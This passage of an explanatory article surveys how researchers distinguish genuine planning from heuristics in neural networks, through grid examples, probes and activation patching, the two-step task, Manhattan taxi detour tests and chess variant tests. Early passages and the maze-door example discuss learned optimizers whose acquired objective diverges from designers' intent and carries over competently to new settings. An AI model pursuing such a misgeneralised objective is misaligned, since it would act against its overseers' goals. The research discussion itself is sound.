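# Telling general planning ability apart from domain-specific heuristics in trained networks

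## What planning in general means and how a shortcut can imitate it

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of possible courses of action. A classical chess program does this by trying moves and replies on an internal copy of the board, then playing the move whose continuation comes out best. A programmer wrote that procedure, so anyone can check that it is there. A neural network's procedure is instead learned through training, which adjusts the network's weights, often many millions of numbers, until its outputs match examples or earn reward. The trained network may choose good moves because it works out consequences, or because it has stored many rules of thumb that happen to fit its training tasks. Even a network that works out consequences may do so in only one kind of task.

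Whether a trained network plans generally or relies on heuristics affects what it will do in situations that nobody tested. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. Training searches through possible weights in this way, and it can produce a network that is also an optimizer. Because training selects the network for its score and never writes its objective directly, that objective may differ from the one its designers had in mind. If the network plans only in chess, such a mismatch makes it lose games. A network that could plan towards any goal would pursue whatever objective it had acquired in training just as competently. Hubinger and colleagues are most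 concerned about optimizers whose objective and search procedure both carry over to the real world. A collection of rules of thumb would more probably just stop working when used equally far from its training tasks.

### Plans, look-ahead, search and heuristics

Definitions of planning in reinforcement learning (training by reward) usually require an explicit transition model, a representation of what state follows from each action. That requirement is awkward for a model-free agent, which learns from reward without being given such a model or made to build one. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore relaxed it in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They say an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those plans when it acts. They don't specify how the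 agent must make the predictions. They note that this definition stays close to classical AI, where planning is the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and to neuroscience, where it is the selection of actions by the desirability of their outcomes.

A system can produce a plan and then act on something else, so a readable plan does not show that the third condition is met. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned preferences override a working look-ahead mechanism. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that language models write out deep lines of play but choose their moves based on shallow ones.

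Look-ahead requires less than planning in the full sense. It means using information about possible future moves to choose the current one, perhaps along a single line of play. Search requires more. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines it as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. An agent could therefore plan without searching, by improving one plan until it works. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found look-ahead along one line in the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, but whether that network also compares lines remains in dispute.

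A heuristic maps features of the current situation to an action or a judgement without working out consequences. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it a "domain-specific rule of thumb" and describes how classic game programs combine planning with heuristics by searching a few moves ahead and then using a heuristic to judge the resulting positions. Finding heuristics in a network is therefore not evidence against planning.

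Some researchers define planning by an agent's behaviour rather than its internal process. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, ask whether a definition should exclude a deep network that has learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly. They measure planning by behaviour, looking for agents that generalise easily across a huge range of situations, learn from relatively little data, and perform better when given more computation time. Hubinger and colleagues take the contrary view about optimizers, which they define by internal process. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but they don't count it as an optimizer because its designer searched for a way to do this and the cap itself runs no such search.

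"Near-perfect" describes how well an imitation does in the situations somebody tested, and we ask about the mechanism to predict what happens in the others. If the imitation were perfect in every possible situation, the disagreement would hardly matter in practice.

### Three agents in a small grid

In a simple example, an agent moves on a grid of five columns and five rows with a goal in the top right corner. It can step right, left, up or down. If a step would take it off the grid or into a wall, it stays where it is. During training there are no walls, and the agent starts from any of the 24 squares other than the goal.

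One agent has a stored table with 24 entries, one move for each square. Another follows a heuristic of stepping sideways until it reaches the goal's column, then up or down towards the goal. The last agent runs a breadth-first search. It lists the squares it could reach in one move, then in two, and so on until the list includes the goal, and then takes the first step of the shortest route, preferring "right" where routes tie. From every starting square, all three walk right along their row to the last column and then up, so no record of their behaviour in training, however long, would distinguish them.

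If the goal moves to the top left corner, the table still leads to the top right, but the heuristic and the search both find the new goal.

If the goal is back in its original place, a wall is on the third square of the bottom row, and each agent starts in the bottom left corner, the table and the heuristic both take one step right and then push against the wall forever, while the search agent steps up and goes around it.

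The final change removes the wall and makes each step to the right move the agent two squares. The agent starts on the square immediately to the left of the goal. The table, the heuristic and the search all choose "right", which would now take the agent past the edge, so the agent stays where it is and they choose "right" again. The search fails because its transition model still has a step to the right covering one square. Once that model has the new rule, the search alone steps left, away from the goal, and its next step right lands on the goal.

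These changes suggest three degrees of generality. An agent may handle new instances, such as a different start, goal or arrangement of walls in the same game; it may handle changed rules; or it may handle new domains. A domain is a family of tasks that share objects, rules and goals, such as chess or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. General planning ability here means planning that still works when the instance, the rules and the domain change, provided the new rules are known. Breadth-first search is general in this sense because it needs only a start state, a test for the goal, and a function that lists what follows from each action, and none of these has to involve squares. The agent in the grid lacked generality only because somebody had built one particular function into it.

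These methods also differ in what their policies (mappings from situations to actions) take as input. The stored table takes only the state, *s*. The heuristic and the built-in search take the state and the goal, *G*. A policy that works across domains must also take a description of the domain, *D*. *GADAR* (2026), a system for learning to solve classical planning problems, uses this form, π(*s*, *G*, *D*). Most learned policies cannot run outside their own domain because the network has no input for another domain's objects and actions.

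The word "generalisation" in a paper's abstract may refer to much less than this. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) distinguishes three kinds: generalisation to other states, to other states and goals, and to other states, goals and problem sizes. All three involve new instances in the sense used here. Some formal work supports treating changed rules as a further step. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) combine their own theorem with earlier work to argue that adapting to altered environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. An agent can plan well in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody interferes with one of them.

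### Why correct answers never quite prove planning

A lookup table can store the right move for every grid in any finite list. A perfect score on the list therefore can't rule out such a table, and a longer list only requires a longer table.

This argument is limited because a real network has to fit its table into its weights and has to have seen the entries during training. Even on the small grid, there are 600 ways to place a start and a goal on 25 squares, and each of the remaining 23 squares may or may not hold a wall, which makes about five billion arrangements (some of them impossible to solve). A network that trained on ten thousand of these and then solves new ones drawn at random cannot be relying on a look-up table of stored answers.

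A better heuristic is much harder to rule out. "Step towards the goal, and if a wall is in the way, step up" gets round the single wall in the example. It would fail at a dead end, but someone could then add a clause about dead ends. Each clause uses some of the network's capacity and must have been worth learning, so the explanation becomes less plausible as clauses are added, though never impossible.

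The odds that a network plans, given a test result, are the odds before the test multiplied by the probability of the result if the network plans and divided by the probability of the result if it follows a heuristic. Suppose, with invented figures, that a planner would solve 99% of walled grids of some type and a simple heuristic 60%. If the network solves twenty in a row, the ratio of the two probabilities is about 22,000 to 1 in favour of planning. Against an improved heuristic that solves 97%, the same twenty successes give a ratio of only about 1.5 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Success on a test is therefore stronger evidence of planning when the best rival heuristic would do badly on it. The most useful test cases are those where the planner and the heuristic would choose different moves, like the step away from the goal in the grid with the double step. This method is limited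 because the tester has to have thought of the rival heuristic.

Richens and colleagues show that behaviour can nevertheless establish something definite about what a policy contains. They consider an agent that can pursue chains of up to *n* sub-goals and achieves each such goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. They then offer the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Its first action gives away which goal it has the better chance of reaching, and from enough of these choices they can work back to the environment's transition probabilities. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, and *P̂* is the estimate recovered from the policy, then

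|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error is at most about 0.105 for chains of up to 51 sub-goals, a δ of 0.1 and a true probability of one half, and this bound shrinks as the chains get longer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original theorem beyond fully observed environments.

This is a strong result, but Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't establish planning. The theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but leaves open whether the agent uses it. It holds for any policy, however constructed, including an enormous table with an entry for every state and every goal. Such a table would contain full information about how the grid works, but the agent would only look up its next action. The theorem doesn't extend to myopic agents. If the goals concern only the immediate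 result of the next action, a policy can be optimal and still contain no information about the transition probabilities.

### The range between a table and brute-force search

Unlike the agents in the grid, a trained network need not be a pure type. The possibilities range from a look-up table to exhaustive search with no heuristic. After the look-up table come heuristics of widening scope: a rule for one particular wall, a rule for any wall in the bottom row, a rule for any single wall anywhere. Closer to exhaustive search are systems that look a few steps ahead and use a heuristic to evaluate the result. This range probably has no sharp boundary. For example, a rule that handled dead ends of every shape would have to trace the corridor in some way to find out whether it was closed, which is already a form of looking ahead.

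Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect mixtures. In their toy model, training has a total budget *P* of optimization power, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend its budget on tuned heuristics, which it has to spread over all *N* situations, or it can spend *f*(*x*) of it on producing a network that does *x* bits of optimization for itself whenever it meets a situation. Each situation then benefits from

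(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Setting the derivative to zero gives *f* ′(*x*) = *N*. If, for illustration, *f*(*x*) = *x*², the best value of *x* is *N*/2, and the remaining budget of *P* − *N*²/4 goes into heuristics. More varied training favours search, but unless search uses up the whole budget, the best network contains both search and heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the assumptions are crude.

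A preference for compact solutions favours search, because a short program that solves any maze takes less room than a list of every turn through one long maze. A limit on computing time favours heuristics, because a network that must answer in one forward pass, a single run from input to output, can perform only as many steps in sequence as it has layers. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15. They tested for look-ahead only in positions that seemed hard to judge by heuristics, and left open how look-ahead and heuristics combine in ordinary play.

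### Failing to plan and not knowing the rules

The search agent that stood beside the goal choosing "right" forever had a sound planning procedure but the wrong rule. It behaved exactly like the table and the heuristic, and this is the main difficulty in interpreting any test that takes a network into a new domain. A low score may mean that the network cannot plan there, or that it plans well using false predictions.

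The obvious control is to supply the rules. For a language model, the tester can write them into the prompt, and a system like *GADAR* already takes the domain description as an input. For an agent that searches with a learned transition model, the experimenter can replace that model with the true simulator and leave the search unchanged. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison. In Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man, a larger search budget went with lower reward when the search ran on the learned model (a rank correlation of −0.54). The figure was the same for mazes like those in training and for out-of-distribution mazes, a kind absent from the training data. One natural explanation is that more search on a faulty model mostly gives the model's errors more chances to mislead the agent. Someone who saw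 only the scores could easily have blamed the search rather than the model.

A network that is given the rules has not necessarily learned them. A careful tester would first check that the network correctly predicts the results of single moves, and only then count a failure to combine moves as a failure of planning.

Goals cause a similar confusion. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes to a door, where every door in training is red. In a test with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may take an efficient route to one of the red objects. It would then score zero because its goal did not carry over to the new maze, even though its route-finding did.

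### Reading and changing what is inside a network

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so researchers also examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into observational ones, which show what a network represents, and interventional ones, which show what it uses.

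The standard observational tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from the activations. In the grid, one might train a probe to read off, for each square, whether the agent will step onto it later and from which side. The probe might succeed because the network holds a plan, or only because the present square determines the whole future route in the empty training grid. A probe could therefore do well on the table agent too. Bush and colleagues control for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input, without the network, and checking that it does much worse. Jenner and colleagues instead compared the trained network with a copy that had random weights. Their probe predicted where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy on the trained network and 15% on the copy, so the accuracy did not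 come from the probe alone. Neither control shows that the network uses the information.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a language model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". If copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower sentence makes the model place the Colosseum in Paris, that activation was sufficient to carry the difference. The researcher can also copy activations from a deliberately corrupted input into the run on a good one. If the right answer disappears, the network needed the information that was replaced. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists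 "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" among the technique's other names.

Patching can detect only what differs between the two inputs, so the choice of inputs matters a lot. Jenner and colleagues picked small changes to a chess position that altered the strong network's move but barely affected a weaker network, so that shallow heuristics were unlikely to explain the altered move. The usual control is to make the same patch elsewhere in the network and compare the effects. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) notes that patching may overlook effects spread over many components, and reports that probes could read some opponent moves for which patching gave no conclusive result.

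Ablation is a blunter method that removes a component and measures what gets worse. Researchers usually remove a component by setting its output to zero, though *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also lists replacing it with an average, random values or values from another input. The network may never normally produce a zero there, in which case a drop in performance shows only that something broke. Researchers therefore ablate comparable components as well. Jenner and colleagues blocked the pathways that seemed to compute what a piece could do after a future move, and found that blocking the pathways for other types of piece made little difference.

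Steering changes behaviour in a direction predicted beforehand, usually by adding a chosen vector to the activations. Bush and colleagues took the vector *w* that a probe had learned for "the agent will never step here" and added it at the squares on a short route, together with a vector pointing down a longer one. If the agent then takes the long route, the probe had found something that guides action. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change that brings the probe's reading up to a chosen value α. For activations *h* and a probe vector *p*, they replace *h* by

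*h* + *p* · max(0, α − *h*·*p*) / ‖*p*‖²,

which does nothing if the reading is already high enough. The control is to add random directions of matched size, since a large enough push in any direction will disturb a network. In Sokoban, the vectors from trained probes redirected the agent far more often than random ones did.

Probes thus give evidence about whether a network forms plans, and interventions about whether those plans influence what it does. Evaluation, the middle condition, is the hardest to test. Ideally, a test would show that the network drops a plan because of the plan's predicted result. For example, researchers could put a wall across the route that a probe has just decoded and check whether the decoded route changes before the agent moves. But a heuristic such as "erase any route that touches a wall" could produce the same change.

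All of these methods work on one task at a time, so even complete success in the grid would not show whether the network plans anywhere else. To find that out, the researcher has to look for mechanism reuse, in which the same internal components do the planning in different tasks. The obvious test is to locate the components in one domain, ablate them, and see whether planning also fails in another domain while skills that need no planning survive. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compared planning circuits across several language tasks and concluded that its models do not use the same circuit for all of them.

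## Tests that change the goal, the map or the rules

Psychologists had to tell planning from habit in animals long before anyone trained a neural network. Their classic test is reward devaluation, which Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) explain in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* A rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenter then spoils one flavour, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. The rat returns to the levers with the pellet supply switched off, so that it can't learn from new pellets that one lever has become a bad choice. A rat that predicts which pellet each lever delivers will avoid the lever for the spoiled flavour, while a rat that repeats whatever was rewarded before will press both as it used to.

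Animals tend to pass this test early in training but can fail it after extensive training, which researchers have interpreted as a shift from planning to habit. The result therefore depends on how long the animal has practised as well as on its abilities.

In latent learning tests, the learner finds out the layout first and the reward later. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologist Edward Tolman's finding that rats that have explored a maze freely can later use what they learned to reach a goal efficiently. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) describes a human version, in which experimenters taught people which choices led to which end states and only then told them what each end state was worth. Good choices immediately afterwards could come only from planning, because no choice had yet been rewarded.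 However, the planning faded quickly as the task went on.

Both methods change the value of an outcome but not the map, like moving the goal in the five-by-five grid. The rule "step towards the goal" passed that test without any planning, and animal learning has a comparable shortcut. An agent can store, for each action, how often each later state tends to follow it, a summary called the successor representation. To value an action, it multiplies those frequencies by the states' current values and adds the results, without simulating each step. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) points out that values computed this way respond to devaluation. They would not adjust in the same way to a new wall, because the stored frequencies would still describe the old maze. Devaluation can therefore rule out the simplest habits, but to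 rule out more sophisticated ones, a tester has to change which states the actions lead to.

### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduces a game in which habit and planning repeatedly disagree. In each round, the player first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. On either screen, the player chooses between two further options, each with its own probability of paying out. These probabilities drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning, while the 70/30 split stays fixed.

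The literature calls the habit learner "model-free" and the planner "model-based". After choosing option *a* in the first stage and receiving a reward *r* (1 or 0), the simplest habit learner adjusts the stored value of that option:

*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + α (*r* − *Q*(*a*)),

where α is the learning rate. The screen in between doesn't appear in this formula. The planner uses the same kind of update for the options on the two screens, but it works out the values of A and B afresh from its transition model:

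*Q*(*a*) = *P*(pink | *a*) · *V*(pink) + *P*(blue | *a*) · *V*(blue),

where *V* is the value of the better option on that screen.

Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and α is 0.5. The player chooses A, lands on the blue screen (the rare transition) and wins. The habit learner raises the value of A to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5, so it repeats A. The planner raises the value of the winning option on the blue screen to 0.75. It then values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675, so it switches to B, which has not yet been rewarded but leads to the blue screen more often. If the win had come on the pink screen, both would have repeated A.

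Real players don't always pick the option with the higher value. The usual assumption is that they choose A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β (*Q*(A) − *Q*(B)))),

where a larger β means more consistent choices. With β at 5, the habit learner in the example repeats A 78% of the time and the planner 38%. Daw and colleagues had 17 people play 201 rounds each, and their choices fell in between. A win made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Daw and colleagues then fitted a weighted mixture of the two values to each person's choices, and the planner's median weight was 39%. A player with that weight would repeat A in the example about 64% of the time.

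### Habits that pass for planning

Akam and colleagues showed that a much simpler rule, which they call "reward-as-cue", makes the same switch. The rule is to choose B if the last round gave a reward on the blue screen, and A if it gave a reward on the pink screen. If the last round gave no reward, the rule is to choose the option that usually leads to the other screen. This is a heuristic because it doesn't predict any consequences, but after a reward on the blue screen it picks B, just as the planner does.

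They simulated the rule in a simplified game, with 80/20 transitions and only one option per screen. One screen pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap every 50 rounds. A win suggests that the screen just visited is the good one, and a loss suggests that it is the bad one. Between swaps, this inference is right 80% of the time, so the rule makes the better first choice in 80% of rounds. With well-chosen settings, the rule earned more than the simple habit learner. It can still be distinguished from the planner, because only the last round affects its choice, whereas the planner's choices also reflect earlier rounds.

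A strategy that Akam and colleagues call "latent-state" is harder to distinguish from planning. It estimates which screen is currently the good one and looks up the matching choice. Starting from even odds, one win on the blue screen raises the probability that blue is the good screen to 80%, and a second win raises it to 94%, ignoring the small chance of a swap in between. Earlier rounds affected its choices much as they affected the planner's, even many rounds later, and it earned about as much. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting models to simulated sessions of 10,000 rounds, but people typically play about 200.

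The original game also gives players little reason to plan. In simulations, the planner won 55.7% of rounds and the habit learner 55.8%. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) found no gain from planning across a wide range of settings. Planning does help in the simplified game, where the planner won 64.9% of rounds and the habit learner 59.4%, but the larger difference between good and bad choices also makes the regularity behind the imitations easier to learn.

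When Akam and colleagues applied the usual analysis to the simplified game, even the simple habit learner appeared to plan. An agent that already prefers the better option tends to repeat it, and that option produces more wins after common transitions and more losses after rare ones. A preference from earlier rounds can therefore look like a reaction to the last round. The effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for whether the last choice had been the better one.

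The more thorough remedy is to change the transitions too. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) uses a version of the game in which A and B occasionally swap the screens they usually lead to. After a swap, the rule "Blue paid out, so choose B" usually sends the player to the wrong screen, while a planner that keeps its transition model up to date can adjust. The double step to the right served the same purpose in the grid.

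### Networks and language models in the two-step task

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, studied recurrent networks, which carry activations forward from one step to the next. At each step, the network received an observation and its own previous action and reward. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning on a long series of related problems and then froze the weights, so any further learning had to happen in the activations. Given a new choice between two levers with unknown payouts, the frozen network tried both and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard learning algorithms.

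An earlier paper from the same group, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), tested such a network on a version of the two-step task that makes planning more worthwhile. Under the usual analysis, the network showed the planner's pattern even though a model-free algorithm had trained it, so the way an agent was trained doesn't settle how it chooses. But Akam and colleagues had produced the same pattern with habits. Ji-An and Mattar (2022) followed this up in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* They trained recurrent networks of this kind on the task and compared the networks' choices with several candidate strategies. The planner and the latent-state strategy fitted best overall, but only the latent-state strategy correctly predicted the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial. The networks also moved closer to that strategy with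 more training, which suggests that they had learned a sophisticated habit.

Language models have played the game too. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) presented it as text to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and interpreted the model's choices as model-based. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments for language models, uses the game to score "model-basedness". A choice counts as model-based if it reflects the previous round's screen and reward, and as model-free if it reflects only that round's first choice and reward. The reward-as-cue rule would score well because it uses exactly the previous screen and reward. *CogBench* games also last only 20 rounds, which makes it hard to check whether earlier rounds matter.

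Kuperwajs and colleagues note that planning can also be mistaken for habit when the planner makes wrong assumptions about the task. For example, Akam and colleagues simulated a planner that revises its transition model too quickly. After A has led to the blue screen once, this planner predicts that A will lead there again, so a win on the blue screen makes it repeat A, much as the habit learner does.

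### Detours on Manhattan taxi routes

Replacing a move the network has chosen is another way to break a learned habit. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this with transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained the transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "north" or "north-west". The models had to predict the next direction and never saw a map. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

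For start and destination pairs absent from training, 96% to 99% of the generated routes were valid, and 97% of those from the model trained on shortest routes were as short as possible. Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

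| Chance of a forced turn at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. If the test rides were about as long, a 1% chance of a forced turn at each step would put at least one in roughly 32% of rides. Since 31% of rides failed, a single forced turn was apparently enough to make most of the affected rides fail.

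Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the model trained on them never had to learn to recover from one. Random walks contain many, so a taxi repeatedly forced off course resembles the taxis in the random-walk model's training data. That model's result, in the second row of the table, is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it looks. In a harsher version of the test, which forces the legal turn that the model ranks lowest, its success rate fell to 51% when each step had a 75% chance of a forced turn.

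Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each model's routes. They kept the intersections in their real positions, generated routes for 6,400 pairs of start and destination, and added a false street only where the real streets couldn't account for a turn. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so the model's false streets didn't look like the result of occasional slips.

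Another test used pairs of different partial routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. A model that correctly tracks its location should accept the same continuations after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on random walks scored 0.50 and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. Vafa and colleagues concluded that all the models were very far from recovering the street map, but later work on the models' internals has partly overturned that conclusion. The taxi routes have since become a benchmark for new training methods, as in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026).

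Vafa and colleagues also ran a detour test on two transformers for the board game Othello. The one trained on synthetic games kept playing almost perfectly legal games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. As with the taxis, varied and aimless training data led to more robust behaviour than expert data.

### Chess with unfamiliar boards and rules

A legal move is weaker evidence that a program tracks the board when legal moves are easy to make by accident. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time. In chess, a typical position has about 30 legal moves, and the chess transformer in the following tests chooses from 1,968 possible outputs, so random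 choices would be legal about 1.5% of the time.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that a transformer with 270 million parameters could reach a grandmaster-level rating in fast games against people without explicit search. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size on about 525 million positions from the same dataset to copy the move preferred by Stockfish, a leading chess engine that does search. Before training, they removed every position that can arise only by promoting a pawn, such as one with three white queens, so that they could test the network on such positions. The table shows how often the network's move was legal and how often it matched Stockfish's first choice.

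| Positions | Legal | Same as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than a set contains | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on squares of the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had clearly learned how the pieces move and could apply this to boards it was not trained on. The quality of its moves is harder to judge because a starting position often has several good moves, so a move that differs from Stockfish's is not necessarily a mistake. On the boards crowded with knights, only 13.8% of the network's moves were among Stockfish's ten best. Such boards have dozens of legal moves, so this may be little better than choosing one at random.

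The network's opening moves are more revealing, because it largely played its usual openings whether or not they suited the position. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, and the best first move depends on that order. In 72% of the 959 shuffled positions, the network moved a pawn from d2 to d4 or from c2 to c4. Stockfish chose those moves in 28% of the positions and spread the rest of its choices over many others.

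The network did better on puzzles, where usually only one move is good at each point. It found the complete solution to 58.8% of familiar puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops. With 1,000 puzzles in each group, the gap could be due to chance. But an extra queen often leaves the tactical pattern intact, so a network that recognises patterns could solve such a puzzle as well as one that calculates. The new puzzles therefore do little to distinguish pattern recognition from calculation.

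Whole games are more demanding. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments between the network and five weakened versions of Stockfish. Among these six players the network came third in standard chess, with 61% of the available points, and fifth in Chess960, with 36%. It came last in Horde, with 15%. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. (Ordinary Stockfish can't play this game, so a version built for chess variants took its place.)

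The two drops support different conclusions. Chess960 has the same rules as standard chess apart from castling, so the fall to fifth place suggests that the network's strength depended partly on familiar patterns. In Horde, Black has a different goal, but the network's input contains only the position and can't specify a new goal. Even a perfect planner with the same input would have tried to checkmate White, which has no king in Horde. The network still won 45 of its 250 games as Black, perhaps because capturing undefended pieces is a good habit in both games.

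The network's rating on Lichess, an online chess server, was 1550 in very fast games of standard chess, 1571 in Chess960 and only 1178 in Horde. The similar ratings in standard chess and Chess960 need not contradict the tournament, because a rating measures a player against others playing the same variant. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so Chess960 weakens both the network and its human opponents. Stockfish searches for its move in either game and loses much less strength, so the network's decline is visible against it.

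Their explanation is plausible, but the Lichess games were not a controlled comparison. In standard chess, the opponents' average rating was 1572, and 14% of the games were against people. In Chess960, the average was 2041, and 57% of the games were against people. The remaining games were against bots. The network also drew 41% of its standard games. It sees only the current position, so it can't tell when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. This may have lowered its standard rating.

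### A good map behind the wrong turns

A network may fail one of these tests for a reason other than the one the test was meant to detect. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map of Manhattan inside the taxi model trained on random walks, even though the model's routes had implied a strange one. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, that the taxi was there. The model also used this information. When they changed the encoded position to another intersection next to the destination, the model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It chose that turn in none of the cases without the change, and in 8% when they inserted random intersections instead.

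The model seems to have had a good map but lost its place on it. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. If the signal for the current intersection becomes weak, the pattern for a similar one can take over, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal weakens sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of those in training but 5.4% of those in the test that produced the strange map.

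A single forced turn disturbed this model's activations no more than a turn the model chose. A long series of detours caused errors because it kept the taxi far from its destination for an unusually long time and on unlikely routes. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, success in the harshest detour test rose from 63% to 72%. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the test with shared continuations, the activations gave the correct intersection after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that had failed the test.

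The original conclusion still holds for the model trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of intersections from its activations with the same accuracy, and it completed none of the rides with harsh detours. The detour test ranked the models correctly, but it could not show why each one failed, and a model that sometimes lost track of its position looked like one that had no map.

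Even the good map doesn't amount to planning. Beckmann and colleagues found that two mechanisms shape the choice of the next turn. One favours turns that are legal at the current intersection, and the other works like a compass, favouring turns that point towards the destination. When they removed the compass, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. Neither mechanism evaluates a route before the taxi takes it, so together they resemble the agent in the grid that steps towards the goal, except that they also avoid walls. In a city of regular blocks, heading in roughly the right direction nearly always works. The model's 97% success when every second turn was random could therefore come from either planning or a map combined with a heuristic. A better test would use rides on which the taxi must first drive away from its destination, for instance to reach the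 only bridge.

Tests that give Sokoban agents larger boards, maze networks changed layouts or Leela composed chess problems raise the same question about the best rival heuristic. Each test also stays within one domain. Researchers couldn't even test the taxi model on another city, because its vocabulary contains only Manhattan's intersections and eight compass directions.

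## Tests in planning problems the model has not met

Unlike the taxi model, a language model can attempt a problem from any domain, because a tester can write the objects, the rules and the goal into the prompt. Finding a domain that is new to a model trained on much of the internet is harder. Testers have tried disguising familiar problems, inventing games, and changing the size or difficulty of well-known puzzles.

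### A problem with its familiar words removed

Researchers in automated planning usually state problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the domain by listing the kinds of fact that can be true and the available actions. Another describes the task by giving the objects, the facts true at the start, and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action is possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

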